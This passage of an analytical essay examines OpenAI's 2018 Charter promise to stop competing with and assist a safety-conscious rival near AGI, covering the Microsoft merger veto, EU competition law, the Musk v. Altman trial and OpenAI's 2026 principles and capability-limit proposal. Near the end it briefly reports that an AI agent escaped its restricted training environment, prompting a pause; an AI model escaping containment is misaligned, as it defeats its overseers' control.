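They also explained why such promises are fragile. A company is more likely to cooperate when it trusts the other side, when both gain from cooperating, and when it has little to gain from cheating. Repeated dealings help, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. If AI advances very quickly, however, development becomes more like a game played only once. The assist clause would take effect near the end of the race, when anyone wanting to punish OpenAI for breaking it may have few chances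 left to do so. The vague wording adds to the problem, since rivals can't respond to a breach they can't identify.

The promise can calm a race early only if the leading project believes it. A leader that expects OpenAI to make excuses instead of stepping aside will keep hurrying rather than spend longer on testing.

OpenAI's 2019 investment deal with Microsoft raised doubt about whether OpenAI could keep this promise. According to Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker investigation, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. At the top was keeping the clause, which Amodei had reportedly pressed for in 2018, and Altman agreed to that demand. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered an added provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. When Amodei confronted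 him, Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and eventually had a colleague confirm it to Altman directly. Altman does not remember this. Tech Brew also reported that Microsoft had received a veto over any merger under the clause.

The story comes from the notes and recollections of a man who now runs a competitor, so it needs some caution, though a contract term is easier to check than a remembered conversation. If the account is right, the veto removed the most complete form of assistance. OpenAI could still have ended its own AGI work or moved researchers to safety research, so "eighty per cent" may be too high. But the veto gave a company with a large stake in OpenAI's success a say in whether OpenAI could fully keep its promise. It was also hard to reconcile with the terms OpenAI had announced that March, under which investors accepted that the Charter came first.

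The merger veto is separate from the limit on Microsoft's rights to AGI. Willison calls this limit the AGI clause and noted that it appeared to end on 27 April 2026.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *OpenAI*, described the promise to stop and assist as still binding after the 2025 restructuring. Not For Private Gain noted in 2026 that the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, so it would have considerable power over any decision to apply the promise. It is less clear whether stopping to assist another project would count as a safety decision, in which shareholders' interests carry no weight. If the directors treated it as a business decision, they could weigh the mission against the loss of nearly all the company's value.

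### The obstacle of competition law

Even a sincere attempt to keep the promise could be illegal. Hua and Belfield analysed the clause under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits companies from making agreements that restrict competition. The rule can apply to American laboratories that do business in Europe. The European Commission can fine companies that break it up to 10% of their worldwide annual turnover and order them to stop, and the agreement is void.

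A promise that OpenAI makes entirely on its own falls outside the prohibition, but coordinating with rivals carries legal risk. Supporters of the clause have suggested persuading other leading laboratories to adopt it, which would help with the problem of third competitors. Hua and Belfield advised OpenAI not to contact competitors about this, because an understanding between them could break the law even if nobody acted on it. A series of matching public announcements might be enough to count as such an understanding.

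European competition law could also make the promise difficult to carry out. Joint research raises the most concern under that law when both companies could have developed the product alone, are close to launching it, and have no strong competitors left. If a rival were two years from AGI and OpenAI were close behind, the two could fit that description well. Agreements that benefit consumers can be exempt, but the companies would have to prove that working together made AGI safer and that a less restrictive measure, such as more auditing, would not be enough. Regulators normally assume that competition improves products, so OpenAI would need evidence that the race to AGI was making them worse.

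The exemption also requires effective competition to continue. Hua and Belfield called this a catch-22, because the more competitors remain, the safer the agreement is legally and the less it does to reduce racing. They recommended cooperating early, combining complementary skills, and moving the assisting company's staff into safety research instead of shutting its work down. Where possible, they preferred that a company slow down or change direction without coordinating with the leader. That would satisfy OpenAI's promise to stop competing but provide little of the promised assistance.

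Their analysis covers the law as it stood in 2021, and a regulator facing a credible risk of catastrophe might be more flexible. But the uncertainty remains. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, described American laboratories' fear that cooperating on safety would attract antitrust scrutiny from the Department of Justice or the Federal Trade Commission.

### Has a rival met the conditions?

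In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a merger but did not go through with it. The Information reported that a deal could have put Amodei in charge of OpenAI, and that Sutskever said in a deposition that Anthropic initially expressed "excitement" about the idea. No known evidence connects the talks to the assist clause, although a merger would have resembled what the clause describes, since Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over how to handle the risks of AI. The talks arose from a leadership crisis at OpenAI, and there is no sign that the board had concluded that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

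In June 2025 Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started", referring to artificial superintelligence, and the New Yorker investigation suggested that this was arguably the point at which the Charter called for OpenAI to start working with its competitors. daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* (2026) summarises an essay which argued that OpenAI had met its own condition and should stop competing. The essay's reasons were that Altman's forecasts now put AGI roughly two years away and that OpenAI's main models ranked below those of Anthropic and Google.

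The essay's account of the concern behind the clause is well supported, since several companies were racing and their leaders thought AGI was near. But the forecasts are weaker evidence than its argument requires, because someone can expect AGI within two years without expecting a particular rival to build it. If there were a 60% chance that somebody would succeed in two years, and three laboratories were equally likely to be first, each would have a 20% chance of being first. OpenAI could also believe that AGI was two years away because it expected to build it itself.

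Model rankings are weak evidence that a rival will build AGI "before we do". They compare released models on particular tests, and the order can change with the next release. They don't cover unreleased models or measure how close any laboratory is to AGI as the Charter defines it. A long and widening lead would be stronger evidence.

The rankings also don't measure values or safety. Anthropic has a plausible claim to pass both tests, given its founders' history, but that claim needs evidence about its conduct and aims, and Google would need a separate case. If both companies were ahead and qualified, OpenAI would still have to choose which to assist, and helping one could intensify its race with the other.

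## How the Charter was received in 2018 and its standing since

When the Charter came out, a choice between rivals close to AGI seemed remote. The Next Web reported on 10 April 2018 that OpenAI had no current timeline for AGI, and that even people who believed in AGI tended to think it was decades away. The Charter received little coverage, and most of the known responses come from technology journalists and people who already worried about advanced AI, so they are a poor guide to what machine-learning researchers in general thought.

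### Readers in April 2018

The Next Web focused on OpenAI's ambition. It said the mission was now to develop systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which confuses the mission with one way of achieving it. It also wrote that OpenAI still had Musk's "sense of ambition", although he had recently distanced himself from the organisation.

The article welcomed OpenAI's nonprofit status, saying that with more than $1 billion in funding, the laboratory could work on technology without worrying about shareholders. But OpenAI had received only a fraction of that sum. According to KTVU, Brockman testified in 2026 that Musk had emailed him before the launch to say that the $100 million Altman planned to announce was too low and should be $1 billion. By April 2018, Altman was already talking to possible investors.

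The Next Web overstated the assist clause when it reported that OpenAI would "back off and discontinue its research" if another company seemed to be on the verge of AGI. OpenAI promised to stop competing, which does not necessarily mean stopping research, and only with projects that are value-aligned and safety-conscious. The article also left out OpenAI's promise to assist such a project, which might require OpenAI's researchers to keep working.

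Sutskever told The Next Web that there "wasn't really precedent" for building an organisation meant to make the long-term impact of AI go well. He said OpenAI had worked with other institutions, which he did not name, to make sure the principles felt right to others in the community. The Charter's own mention of outside feedback is slightly less specific.

People who worked on AI safety received the Charter more warmly. One researcher, who wrote a weekly digest of work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), was "very excited" by it. The researcher quoted the assist clause and took the Charter as a sign that the important developers could cooperate and avoid a race, which was a generous inference from one laboratory's promise.

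In an online discussion among people interested in AI risk, one reader thought the Charter seemed genuine, not like an attempt to appease critics. That reader had seen nobody else there mention it and wondered whether their own enthusiasm was naive. Another found the Charter encouraging because OpenAI's aims had once seemed dubious or confusing, but did not know the organisation well enough to judge whether it could stick to its principles.

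The second reader was thinking partly of an interview that Musk and Altman gave when OpenAI started in 2015. Musk said the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, and Altman said anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. The Charter contains no such promise. The change was less abrupt than it looks, because Karpathy had said within weeks of the launch that OpenAI was "not obligated to share everything", and in January 2016 Brockman had described everything except the mission as a tactic.

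### Clark's testimony to Congress

On 18 April 2018 OpenAI presented the Charter to lawmakers. Clark told the House subcommittee that OpenAI was a nonprofit research company whose goal was to ensure that "powerful artificial intelligence benefits all of humanity", through technical work and analysis of AI's effects. The term AGI does not appear in his own remarks, only in the text of the Charter, which he attached at the end.

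Clark wanted it to become easier and more acceptable for companies to commit publicly to standards that suited the technology's impact, and he offered the Charter as an example. The Charter's text does not mention this purpose. Earlier in the testimony, he had argued that ethical norms agreed on by researchers, companies and policymakers could become "templates for law". On this view, a voluntary promise is useful even if nobody can enforce it, because legislators can later copy it.

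His evidence that norms work came from research on biased AI systems. When researchers exposed a bias, he said, the operators usually made substantive changes without any new law. But fixing a biased product is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up a race for AGI, so the example is weak evidence that OpenAI or anyone else would honour a promise like the assist clause.

Clark also asked the government to measure AI progress and complained that companies developing self-driving cars kept their performance figures secret. He did not connect this to the assist clause, though similar secrecy about AGI would make the clause harder to apply.

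None of the journalists and readers who responded that April commented on the sentence about needing "substantial resources", noticed that OpenAI had not promised to remain a nonprofit, or asked who would decide whether a rival was value-aligned. The assist clause was unusual and generous, and a nonprofit's remark about money must have seemed routine by comparison. The sentence about resources mattered sooner than the assist clause, because OpenAI created the capped-profit company less than a year later.

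### Inside OpenAI and in court

The journalist Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in 2020 that OpenAI used the Charter internally, including to judge its staff. This is better evidence that the Charter mattered than anything in the public response, because employees have a practical reason to learn a text that managers use to assess them. It is not evidence of how much the Charter constrained the managers themselves.

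The Charter played only a small part in *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly, and accused Microsoft of helping them. According to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026), he sought up to $134 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and an order undoing the 2025 restructuring.

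On 4 May Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Brockman about the Charter's statement that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and asked whether he might have breached that duty. Brockman said he did not believe he had, and that OpenAI had created "the most well-resourced non-profit in history". A large endowment could help OpenAI serve humanity, but its size doesn't show that OpenAI has done so.

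Musk based his legal claims on his donations and on OpenAI's founding purpose. Bloomberg's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he admitted no contract governed the donations. He said he had relied on his understanding of the mission and a review of the "corporate charter". He must have meant the certificate of incorporation, since the Charter did not exist when he made his early donations. OpenAI's lawyer noted at the trial that Musk had stopped his quarterly payments of $5 million in May 2017, almost a year before the Charter.

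The same confusion arises in reports of the closing arguments. Bloomberg wrote that, according to Molo, OpenAI's "founding charter" required it to open-source its technology and prioritise safety. The phrase apparently also refers to the certificate, since the Charter came out more than two years after OpenAI was founded.

Some of the testimony related to the Charter's concern about racing. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, described the staff meeting in February 2018 at which Musk explained his departure. Achiam thought Musk wanted to race towards AGI for fear of who else might get it, and told him this was unsafe. Musk called him a "jackass". Amodei, who reportedly argued for the assist clause, later gave Achiam a golden jackass trophy inscribed with praise for his stand on safety. Brockman recalled Musk saying at the meeting that there was no point in the sheep "dictating safety" if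 the wolves were not.

Both witnesses had reasons to make Musk look reckless. Achiam holds a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million, and Brockman was a defendant. Still, their accounts suggest that some staff were arguing about the danger of a race less than two months before OpenAI promised in its Charter to withdraw from one.

The trial also produced evidence on the Charter's commitment to do the research needed to make AGI safe. Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, testified that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety and that he had not seen the company put profit first. But the work he described, such as training models to answer appropriately and monitoring how people use them, mainly protects users of existing products. Some of it may also apply to AGI, but the number of staff alone is not enough to judge whether OpenAI is doing enough.

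On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. OpenAI had argued that he could not claim for any harm before August 2021, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

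Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) emphasised that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explained that they also left open whether Microsoft had aided a breach and whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business counted against him. The verdict therefore does not establish that OpenAI kept to its mission, let alone to the Charter.

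### The principles of April 2026

The day before the trial began, OpenAI published a new statement under Altman's name, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). It repeats the mission and sets out five headings: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It is much longer than the Charter but uses the term AGI only twice, compared with twelve times in the Charter, and does not define it.

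| Subject | The Charter, 2018 | *Our principles*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power | Avoid enabling uses that "unduly concentrate power" | Resist the consolidation of power; make key decisions about AI through democratic processes |
| Other AGI projects | Stop competing with a qualifying leader and assist it | Expect periods of collaboration to solve serious problems "before proceeding further" |
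| Money | Expect to need substantial resources; minimise conflicts of interest | Buy huge amounts of computing power to spread prosperity; no mention of conflicts |
| Fiduciary duty | Owed primarily to humanity | No mention |
| Openness | Publish less research for safety and security reasons | Release systems in steps so that society can adapt |
| Future changes | The Charter will guide OpenAI throughout AGI's development | OpenAI will change its principles as it learns and be transparent about it |

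The passage on collaboration comes closest to the assist clause. Altman wrote that OpenAI might need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" on alignment, safety or social problems before continuing. This is broader than the assist clause in one respect, because it could apply while OpenAI is in the lead. But it is only a forecast, and it would not require OpenAI to stop competing with anyone.

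Altman also called the fear of releasing GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect, but credited the episode with teaching OpenAI to deploy its systems in steps. The evidence from 2019 was too inconclusive to show that the fear was misplaced.

heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) saw a maturing company in the new text and described its tone as more personal, conciliatory and political than the Charter's. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* was more critical. It argued that the principles doubled as a justification for OpenAI's business decisions, and that under "adaptability" the company had explicitly reserved the right to change course. Altman's text partly bears this out. He presented the purchase of computing power on a scale far beyond OpenAI's revenue as a consequence of its belief in universal prosperity.

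The Charter was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026, where the company described it as the principles "we use to execute on OpenAI's mission". OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California requires the company to publish the Charter.

OpenAI was already using the new list elsewhere. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) wrote that "five core principles" guide its work, and listed the five from April. OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* lists the same five and does not mention the Charter. OpenAI therefore had two sets of guiding principles, and the new set did not include the Charter's promise to assist a rival.

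In its June agenda, OpenAI now supported state laws that require developers to report on catastrophic risks and safety incidents, as well as a federal framework that would replace state rules on the same risks. Policy had moved since Clark's testimony, roughly along the path from voluntary norms to law that he had hoped for, though the laws do not cover stepping aside for a competitor.

### The statement of 30 November 2026

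OpenAI returned to the subject of competition in *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman co-signed. They wrote that, from a commercial perspective, competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a ...". They also considered two overlapping perspectives, the national and the human, and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

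Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarised the proposal that laboratories agree on shared limits, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. Altman and Brockman argued that the rules must be shared so that cautious laboratories do not fall behind. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

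OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number, but two models with similar scores could differ in what they can do with tools or how likely they are to deceive people, so it could not replace direct tests of safety. OpenAI itself proposed basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do.

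Constantin pointed out that OpenAI had not specified where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too dismissive, because the plan would make developers prove their safeguards before going further, but it doesn't restrict anybody until someone sets a threshold.

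### Adaptation or retreat

A sympathetic reader could see these changes as adapting to a different kind of race. By 2026 several companies were near the front, so helping one of them would not have ended the race. Rules that apply to all of them would deal with that problem directly.

The Charter's principles can also conflict here. A merger between two leading laboratories might reduce racing but leave more power in fewer hands, and OpenAI had promised not to enable uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. Altman and Brockman relied on a concern already in the Charter when they praised competition as a check on such concentration.

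OpenAI's conduct in the autumn of 2026 gives this reading some support. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reported that OpenAI had been working on safety with its two main competitors for several weeks. Altman also asked the UN Security Council that September to back shared standards. OpenAI said that in the same month it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped its restricted training environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost". If so, OpenAI was willing to slow down without waiting for an agreement.

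Critics see the April principles as a retreat from the Charter. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* called them a "180-degree shift" on competition because they no longer mention stepping aside. It also inferred that OpenAI would put competitiveness ahead of AI for everyone if it had to. The principles do omit stepping aside, but they don't say that competitiveness would come first. Altman described a different trade-off, giving up some empowerment for more resilience, which is closer to putting safety ahead of access.

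Willison had noticed that the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 no longer mentioned safety. This is weaker evidence of a retreat from the Charter, because the Charter's mission sentence never contained the word "safe" and its safety commitments were in the surrounding text.

The critics' better argument is that the assist clause would require a larger sacrifice, because OpenAI would have to give up its own attempt to build AGI whatever other laboratories did. The shared limits depend on an agreement that does not yet exist, and OpenAI could go on competing under them. A temporary pause is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the attempt.

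Adaptation is a good explanation for why OpenAI now prefers common rules to helping a single rival, but it does not explain why Altman said nothing about the assist clause in *Our principles*, where he promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". If the Charter is still in force, he had no change to announce, but OpenAI must still help a rival that meets the conditions. If the April principles replaced it, OpenAI dropped its best-known promise without the explanation Altman promised in the same document.
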